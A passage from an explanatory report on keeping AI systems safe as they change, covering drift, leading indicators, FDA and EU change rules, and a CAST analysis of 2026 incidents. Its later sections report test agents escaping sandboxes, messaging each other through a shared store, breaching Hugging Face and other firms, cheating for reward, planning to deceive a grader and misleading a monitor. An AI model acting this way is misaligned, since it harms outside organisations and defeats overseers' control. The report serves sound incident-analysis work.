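The extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. They point out that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. They also note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff and equipment are short. The assumptions that failed may therefore have been about conditions on the ward more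 than about the model.

A checklist like the one for the Dutch sepsis alert would not have revealed this problem. A named doctor could still have approved the threshold, and all the staff could still have completed their training. The hospital learned about the problem from its nurses, and it could act because someone had the authority to switch the alerts off.

This episode involved an older version of the model, which used the same weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in November 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that the second version's accuracy still varied considerably between institutions and that it produced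 many false alerts. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

A ward's patient population can also change too slowly for nurses to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the training period. A ward would have to count missed cases for a long time to detect a difference that small.

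### Drift

Drift is gradual change in a system or its use that reduces safety margins without any single failure. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known explanation in a 1997 paper on risk management. He described an organisation as working within three limits: the most it can spend without going out of business, the most work its staff can cope with, and the point beyond which its way of working becomes unsafe.

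Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both pressures push the organisation towards the limit of safe working. People can see the budget and feel the workload, but the safety limit is much harder to see, so when one shortcut does no harm, a slightly bigger one looks reasonable.

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) uses Rasmussen's idea to explain the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas escaped. The plant was losing money, and the company had ordered cuts. Staff had turned off the refrigeration that kept the toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant also raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, so the alarm no longer gave an early warning. Two years before the disaster, an audit had found many of the safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but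 nobody made sure the plant repaired them.

An organisation can drift even if nobody takes a shortcut. Suppose a software company has an AI agent that writes changes to its code. The company's reviewers can check 200 changes a day, and they catch 90% of the unsafe ones they see. At first the agent writes 200 changes a day, so the reviewers see everything and catch 90% of all unsafe changes. The agent then improves, and the volume rises to 500 a day:

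Share of changes reviewed = 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

Overall catch rate = 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%

If one change in 100 is unsafe, the agent used to write two unsafe changes a day, and the reviewers caught 1.8 of them on average. It now writes five, and the reviewers still catch 1.8, so they miss 3.2 a day instead of 0.2. That is 16 times as many, although nobody removed a safeguard and each reviewer works as carefully as before. A manager who tracks only the number of problems found will see no change.

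This calculation assumes the reviewers choose changes at random. They could do better with a program that picks out the riskiest 200. If those contained 80% of the unsafe changes, the overall catch rate would be 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. The reviewers could also skim all 500, but they would have less than half the time for each. Skimming would help only if they still caught more than 36% of the unsafe changes. Carlucci and colleagues' study of AI companies described a similar mismatch, in which review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows.

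### Assumptions and warning signs

To counter drift, Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions that safety depends on and attaching a warning sign to each one. She calls these signs leading indicators because they should appear before an accident. For each indicator, the organisation also records how and when someone will check the assumption, and what to do if it no longer holds.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why somebody has to check that the assumptions behind a system's safe use still hold. Both aircraft had a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane is too close. Leveson describes several assumptions behind its safe use, including that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to obey the device if it contradicted a controller. The control centre had not met the staffing assumption at night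 for some time. The airline involved had not met the training assumption for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking.

The pharmacy's engineer might begin with these invented entries:

| Assumption | Warning sign | When someone checks | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff type in new prescriptions within a day | One has waited more than 24 hours | Every morning | The pharmacist searches the queue before releasing any refill |
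| The pharmacist reads every order | Half the orders take less than 20 seconds to approve | Every week | The manager lowers the hourly target |
| Customers use the agent only for refills | More than 2% of conversations ask for medical advice | Every month, from a sample | The engineer analyses the new use |
| The test results describe the current model | The supplier announces an update, or 500 standard test orders give different results | At each announcement, and every month | The pharmacy keeps or restores the old version until it has tested the new one |

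The last column matters because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. A manager who agreed in March to lower the target will find it harder in June to claim that the pharmacist has simply become quicker. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, since project managers face conflicting pressures.

More measurements do not necessarily help. NASA was collecting 600 a month on its Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and Leveson says none of them helped predict the loss. She recommends choosing which assumptions to monitor by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She thinks this is less prone to error than estimating a probability, for which there is little data on a new system.

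Some evidence suggests that the method is practical. At a drinking-water plant, researchers used an extension of STPA to look for physical warning signs. They found 43, of which 37 were new to the plant, and the staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. This doesn't show that the signs prevented an accident. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind the aircraft collision-avoidance device without unreasonable effort, but she says her experience isn't scientific proof.

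People can set indicators only for assumptions they have noticed. Before April 2025, OpenAI might not have thought to write down its assumption that an answer users approved of was good for them. The pharmacy also needs a way to receive warnings that fit none of its indicators, such as a pharmacist's remark that the agent's orders have begun to look odd. Leveson recommends that, after any incident that came without a warning, the organisation find out which assumption it had missed and add it to the list.

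### Changes that trigger a new analysis

The pharmacy can decide in advance which planned changes must prompt a review. Leveson calls such triggers signposts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, sorts changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system (including its tools and instructions), the safeguards, or the organisation's oversight arrangements. These categories would make a good starting list.

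The engineer doesn't have to redo everything after each change. If she recorded the links between losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, she can follow them. Suppose the agent gains a tool for cancelling orders:

1. She adds the new action to the control structure, along with the feedback the agent will receive about it.
2. She asks the four standard questions about the action. If the agent cancels an order that a patient still needs, the patient could run out of medicine.
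3. She checks whether her hazards cover this. If they mention only wrong parcels, she adds one about missing parcels.
4. She looks for causes. For example, the agent might cancel both of a customer's orders when he meant only one.
5. She looks for older safeguards that the new action weakens. The pharmacist checks parcels before they leave, so he would never see an order that the agent had cancelled.

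A review limited to the part that changed can miss effects elsewhere. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital with four linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The supplier of the first system retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. The hospital's list of triggers should therefore include changes to any system that supplies information to another.

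### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. How well this works depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a pharmacy handles 2,000 orders a day, and a new model makes a dangerous error in one order in 1,000. The model would have to handle about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of at least one such error. That would take 150 days if the pharmacy sent it 1% of orders (20 a day), or 15 days if it sent 10%.

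The pharmacy could instead run the new model silently on every order and compare its answers with the old model's. It would then reach 3,000 orders in a day and a half without posting anything. But a silent trial cannot show how customers and staff will react to the new model.

Either kind of trial works only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI first tried its update on a small group of users, but it had no good measure of sycophancy, so the results supported going ahead.

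Returning to the old version worked better. OpenAI still had that version and began restoring it within three days of completing the release, working gradually to avoid causing new problems. The pharmacy should practise restoring its old model before it needs to, because that model may not work with tools or instructions that staff have changed since.

Rollback cannot undo what has already happened, such as a parcel being posted. It also cannot reverse a change in the people a system serves. Michigan's hospital could not return to the patients it had in 2019, so it switched the alerts off. Switching off alerts is itself dangerous if staff have come to rely on them. An analyst can treat "switch off the alert" as one more control action and ask what the nurses would need to watch more closely afterwards.

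### Updating a safety case

The main claim in the invented safety case for the Dutch sepsis alert was that infants waited no longer for treatment than before. The claim was based on a trial with only 12 cases. After six months of timing new cases, the unit has to decide whether the claim still stands.

Suppose infants waited an average of 3.0 hours before the hospital had the alert. The wait was 2.8 hours in the 12 trial cases, and 3.5 hours in the next 18. The average for all 30 is:

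(12 × 2.8 + 18 × 3.5) ÷ 30 = 3.22 hours

The infants waited 3.5 hours on average over the six months, slightly longer than before, and the staff might blame chance. But suppose the supplier updated the software halfway through that period. The nine infants treated before the update waited 2.8 hours on average, and the nine treated afterwards waited 4.2. Averaging all the cases together hides most of the difference.

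Nine cases are still too few to prove that the update caused the delay, because a few infants with complicated conditions could raise the average, but they are enough to reopen the argument. The unit can return to the earlier version, read the nine records and find out why each doctor waited. The checklist's record of software versions makes it possible to compare delays before and after the update.

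A safety case that uses operating data needs to specify, for each claim, which results would reopen that claim. A new software version should also reopen the claim, even before any results arrive.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law from December 2022, it can include a plan for future changes in its first application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

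A plan has three parts. For a sepsis alert, they might contain the following invented entries:

- **Description of modifications:** once a year, the manufacturer adjusts the formula's weights using the hospital's latest records.
- **Modification protocol:** the manufacturer tests the new weights on the last six months of patients. It installs them only if they detect at least as many cases as the old ones, with no more than three alarms a day.
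- **Impact assessment:** the new weights might work less well for the smallest infants, so the manufacturer reports their results separately.

The FDA says a plan can cover both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically as it learns. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised plans for several classes of device, and that every change must stay within the device's intended use. In its 2023 draft, the FDA also wanted manufacturers to explain how one change would affect another and what their combined effect would be, according to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023). OpenAI's update, whose changes looked good separately, shows why manufacturers should examine these effects.

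These plans combine analysis with checklists. The manufacturer analyzes the dangers once, then applies a fixed test to each new version. This works for a small formula with a narrow purpose, but much less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot describe in advance how the next version will behave in a pharmacy. Plans of this kind also would not have covered the pandemic, because it changed the patients rather than the device.

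The pharmacy could still write a modest plan for its agent. Under the plan, staff could correct the opening hours in the agent's instructions without a review. They could also reword the agent's replies, as long as it then passed the 500 test orders. Adding a tool would always go back to the engineer.

### The EU's rules on monitoring and modification

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. It also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

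In late 2026, neither duty yet applied to high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which can include medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

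Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a later change is substantial if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. After a substantial change, the system counts as new and needs another assessment. The EU's general product guidance does not require repeating tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

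Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start are exempt, including those in a system that keeps learning. This resembles the FDA's approach, though the FDA spells out what a plan should contain. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition covers more later changes but is harder to justify at the start.

It is hard to tell whether several ordinary changes count as substantial modifications. CERRE imagines a retailer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest year of applications, or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. The supplier might replace the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets an interview. Whether the new model counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated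 it. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that do and do not count. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes CERRE's paper. Companies like these have an interest in predictable rules, but the rules are ambiguous on this point.

That guidance was still in preparation in June 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system counts as high-risk. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring among the Commission's plans.

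The modification rule applies only when an AI system changes, so it would not apply when a pandemic changes the patients or when customers find a new use for the pharmacy's agent. The monitoring duty has to cover those cases. The rule may also miss risks from linked systems. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines classify several connected systems as one if they jointly influence a decision about a person. But in CERRE's hospital example, the combination has become riskier even though no single system has had a substantial modification.

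The rules for older systems give companies a reason not to redesign them. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could keep the exemption by leaving an old system unchanged, even when the system's users and surroundings have changed so much that it should be redesigned.

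### Whether frequent updates outrun any analysis

Critics of detailed analysis can argue that AI changes too quickly for it. If an analysis takes weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the engineer may always be studying a version that has already been replaced.

The pace of major updates doesn't by itself make analysis impossible. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, and Google's analysis of its road-closure system took 26 engineer-hours. A partial review would take less time. The engineer's bigger problem is finding out what has changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not given enough detail about the April update in its release notes. The pharmacy could ask its supplier for advance notice of updates and the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

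Much of the analysis also still applies when the model is replaced. A patient's injury is still a loss, and a parcel that doesn't match the current prescription is still a hazard, because neither entry mentions the model. The control structure remains correct as long as the agent keeps the same tools and human supervisors. Most of the unsafe control actions stay the same, since ordering the wrong dose is dangerous whichever model does it.

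The loss scenarios need more work, because a new model may fail for different reasons. It might invent a dose when the record is incomplete, whereas the old model confused drugs with similar names. Test results go out of date first. If the old model misread one drug name in fifty, the pharmacy can infer little from that about the new one.

An analysis can also lead to safeguards that still work after any number of model updates. A guard program that compares orders with prescriptions works the same way whichever model placed the order. But it needs an up-to-date prescription, so the queue remains a danger.

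The objection is much stronger for a system that gains new abilities. A model that learns to write and run its own programs may be able to take actions that are not in the control structure, or even alter the program that checks it. The engineer then has to work out again what the agent can do, preferably with help from people who try to make it misbehave, because retesting the actions on her old list is no longer enough. If a developer adds abilities faster than anyone can work this out, the deployer can refuse the new version or withhold the access that makes the new abilities dangerous.

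### How checklists age

Some checklist items stay useful for longer than anything in an analysis. Whichever model the agent uses, a named person should be able to switch it off, and its logs should be saved. Items tied to a particular technology go out of date sooner. A list of trick questions that fooled last year's model may be useless for testing this year's, because the developer may have trained the new model on them.

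Checklists are also easy to update. OpenAI could respond to the failure in April by adding tests for sycophancy, as surgical teams add an item after an incident. But these updates come after the harm, and each one makes the list longer, so someone has to be willing to remove old items.

The greater weakness of a list is that people can keep ticking an item after it has stopped protecting anyone. In the software company, "trained reviewers check the agent's changes" would be true at 200 changes a day and still true at 500. An old analysis can mislead people in the same way if nobody reads it, and its length may give it more authority than it deserves. But if it records that reviewers must see every change, a reader can check whether that is still possible at the current volume.

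The pharmacy's engineer can give her checklist some of this advantage by writing a reason and an expiry condition beside each item. Beside "The pharmacist checks every order", she could note that this works up to a certain number of orders an hour, and that someone must review the item when orders exceed that limit.

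## What the 2026 incidents with AI agents show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was relying on a closed environment to contain AI agents during testing, but the agents had found ways out. In July they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during tests.

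Unlike the pharmacy's agent, which would serve customers, none of these agents was serving any. They were still parts of AI systems that included a test environment, the staff who ran it and, in Anthropic's case, an outside contractor. Both companies published long accounts, so readers can consider which failures a good checklist would have caught and which needed an analysis of the whole system.

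### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it turned off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could install programs from a shared store inside the company, and flaws in that store let them get out of the sandbox.

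The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training models:

- **12 May:** An agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes, and the store became a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
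- **4–6 July:** Heavy use by the agents crashed the store. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, copied private code and data, and gained high-level control of some of its systems.
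- **19–20 July:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the Hugging Face breach, and they told Hugging Face.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

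Accounts of the agents' purpose differ. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report gives much the same account. METR concluded that most were looking for clues about the program that would score them. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. About 60 mainly sought to learn about the scoring, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents and METR had little time to check the results, so these numbers are approximate.

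### A CAST analysis of the breach

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for analysing accidents. Like STPA, it is based on STAMP, but STPA looks for accidents that could happen and CAST starts from one that did. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Identify the loss, the hazard and the safety constraint that did not hold, and set out the events without assigning blame.
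2. Draw the control structure that should have enforced the constraint.
3. Ask what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements.

In the Hugging Face case, the loss was a break-in at another company. The hazard was that agents under test could act on computers outside their test environment. The first constraint is that agents under test must not be able to do this. The second is that if one does get out, staff must detect it and stop it before it causes harm.

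The table covers the third step. Entries marked "inferred" go beyond what OpenAI and METR published.

| Party | Responsibility | What it took to be true | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers running ExploitGym | Give agents workable tasks in isolation | The agents could not contact each other (inferred) | That agents were sharing their work |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Decide whether an alert justified stopping the run | The run could continue | That agents had reached the internet in May (inferred) |
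| Leaders of the incident response, 5–7 July | Make the environment secure before tests resumed | The repairs had restored isolation (inferred) | That the message board existed, and why it mattered |
| JFrog, which makes the store's software | Fix flaws in its product | OpenAI's report of 6 July covered the problem (inferred) | Other flaws that agents went on to find |
| Hugging Face | Protect its own systems | An unknown outsider had attacked it | That the agents belonged to OpenAI |
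| The agents | Solve each task by the permitted method | A grader would read their records and look for cheating | That OpenAI did no such check |

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May, and responders had linked it to ExploitGym on 27 June. But OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response when they repaired the store. They removed a shared login and blocked the weaknesses that agents had used, but two days after the rebuild the agents were using other weaknesses. After the breach, OpenAI removed the store from that environment, which addresses the whole route rather than only its known flaws.

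An analyst using CAST asks why the decision of 27 June made sense to the people who made it. OpenAI doesn't explain this. The alert may have looked like the test working normally, since agents in a hacking test are expected to probe networks. Or perhaps nobody on call was sure they had the authority to stop an expensive run. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end such activity, which is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it. It also changed the default, so that staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

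A control structure that covered only the July test would miss its connection to earlier training. The model behind most of the attack had been in training during the weeks when the first message board and internet route existed. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the message board a more obvious idea in July. Wiping the store erased the messages but did not change the trained model.

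### Causes in the model's behaviour

The agents could leave the sandbox because its isolation was weak. OpenAI attributes their attempts to leave to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which probably have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained its research model to keep working for a long time, and the agents that reasoned longest were more likely to join the board.

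Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Unauthorised contact between agents had stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

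Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such remarks rarely changed what the agents did, though it based this on scans of 10 to 30 transcripts.

The agents were also wrong about the grading. Within hours they had worked out the answers that would have earned full marks. But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a grader would disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, according to METR, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected. An analyst who looked at the model, the paper and the scoring program separately would have had little reason to expect this behavior.

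In STAMP's terms, the agents were controllers with a faulty process model, but only tests of the AI model itself could show how strongly it would pursue a high score. OpenAI had something to fix both in the model and in the system around it, whichever side is right about whether safety can be a property of a model. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

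### Claude in an open test environment

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three break-ins. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and that all three cases involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.

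Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A later assessment by Anthropic describes all four:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
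- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The exposure had a much simpler cause than the one at OpenAI. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

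### What a checklist would have caught

A checklist item to confirm that the test environment is isolated before each run would probably have prevented all four Claude incidents. Anthropic believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Somebody could have found the mistake by trying to open a website from inside the sandbox, without a control structure or loss scenarios. This finding strongly supports the main argument for checklists, that people leave out familiar precautions.

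The item would have helped less at OpenAI, where the sandbox had no direct connection and getting out depended on flaws that nobody at the company knew about. OpenAI's timeline records three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on 6 July, all of which failed. An agent succeeded about 35 hours later, so a quick check on 6 July could have passed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a stricter check for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before a test begins, the partner has the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic wants this trial to be long, because a test may involve thousands of runs and a short trial could easily miss a rare escape. Such a trial might have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's store if the supervisors had given the model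 enough time.

Confirming that a model is isolated also doesn't help when its internet access is deliberate. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and took unauthorised actions there. Partners who allow internet access need other protections, such as a precise statement of what the model may do and a monitor that can stop it.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence on whether stating the authorised scope helps. When it restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the incident transcript and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At OpenAI, the instructions limited agents to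 one method, but the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways round it. Stating the scope clearly takes little effort and sometimes works, but it cannot be the only protection.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that every task has a solution. Judging by OpenAI's figures, this could remove much of the pressure to cheat. However, experts may not know whether a very hard task is impossible, and a test limited to tasks that some model has already solved could not show that a new model is more capable than the rest.

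Even good checklist items only help if people act on the results. Anthropic had automated checks for flawed training exercises before the incidents. It says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed exercises stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the rules for when reviewers can dismiss a warning.

### What needed a wider view

An inspector could have examined every sandbox at OpenAI individually and found each one properly set up. The agents could still communicate without a direct link, because they all used the same store, which was meant to supply software. No analyst could have checked every pair among 1,200 agents, but asking what the agents shared would have covered every pair. A control structure would have shown the store connected to every agent. The analyst would still have had to recognize that agents could also communicate through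 it.

Together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed any of this.

Responsibility between companies was another weak point. Anthropic's monitoring had focused on how its own staff used agents, and the company admits that it missed "third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. Anthropic may have relied on its partner to close the connection while the partner relied on Anthropic to notice anything strange, though this is an inference. A checklist item such as "isolation confirmed" should name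 the company that confirms it, and someone at the other company should see the result.

News of the break-ins also spread slowly. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. When it announced the attack three days later, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The companies linked the agents to the breach on 20 July, when logins OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

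Anthropic's delays were longer. The January case took about seven months to come to light. A letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that an April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests that the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

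A company can follow a reasonable checklist item such as "Notify affected organisations within a day" only if it knows that something has happened. The second constraint, that staff must find out when an agent gets out, leads to more useful questions about what signal reaches the developer when its agent touches an outside system, and how that system's owner could trace the agent to the developer. In July, the signals came partly from a victim's public statement and a competitor's announcement. Developers could give test agents' traffic a recognisable label and publish a contact address, although traffic from an agent that had taken over another company's computer might not carry the label.

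### The problem of hindsight

The CAST table should be treated with suspicion because it makes the breach look easy to foresee. Anyone who already knows that agents used a shared store to attack Hugging Face can draw a diagram with the store in the middle. Checklist supporters also benefit from hindsight, since most of Anthropic's rules for partners appeared after the incidents they would have prevented.

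Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had seen and how many were harmless, but OpenAI hasn't published these numbers.

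Serious cases were rare in Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then ran a second scan, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million of the transcripts that the first scan picked out. Because that scan was deliberately broad, the rate is a poor guide to the reliability of an alert as specific as the one on 27 June, but it shows why a reviewer might come to expect false alarms.

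Claims about new safeguards call for similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its past incidents and reported a failure as well as successes. One type, which reviews the reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

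Predictions made before the incidents are a fairer test of the method. The 2025 STAMP study of loss of control anticipated failures in which no component breaks down, but it did not fully cover systems with several AI agents, which is what made the Hugging Face breach so unusual. This suggests that the method was useful for anticipating this kind of failure, but it doesn't show that an STPA of OpenAI's test environment in April would have found the message board.

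Published reports leave out incidents that were prevented. If a tester following a checklist found an open connection and closed it, nobody wrote a report, and the same is true if an analysis persuaded a company to give each agent its own store. Published failures therefore can't show how often either approach succeeds. A company that has not searched its records will also appear to have had no incidents.

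Researchers can partly fill this gap by removing a protection and testing the effect in simulation. Anthropic believes that finding and repairing flawed training exercises may have prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulated versions of the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports Anthropic's belief, but it comes from a simulation in which another AI model simulated every computer.

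First explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later said it was no longer confident in that account, and concluded that Claude had tended to misread evidence that it was on the real internet in ways that justified continuing. A CAST analysis based on the July statement would have put too much weight on the open connection and too little on the model.

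Outside investigators can correct such accounts only if they have enough time and access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's remedies will work, which could take months. At OpenAI, three investigators had six days on site, used an OpenAI model for much of the reading, and let the company remove confidential details. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test, so METR's report does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents.
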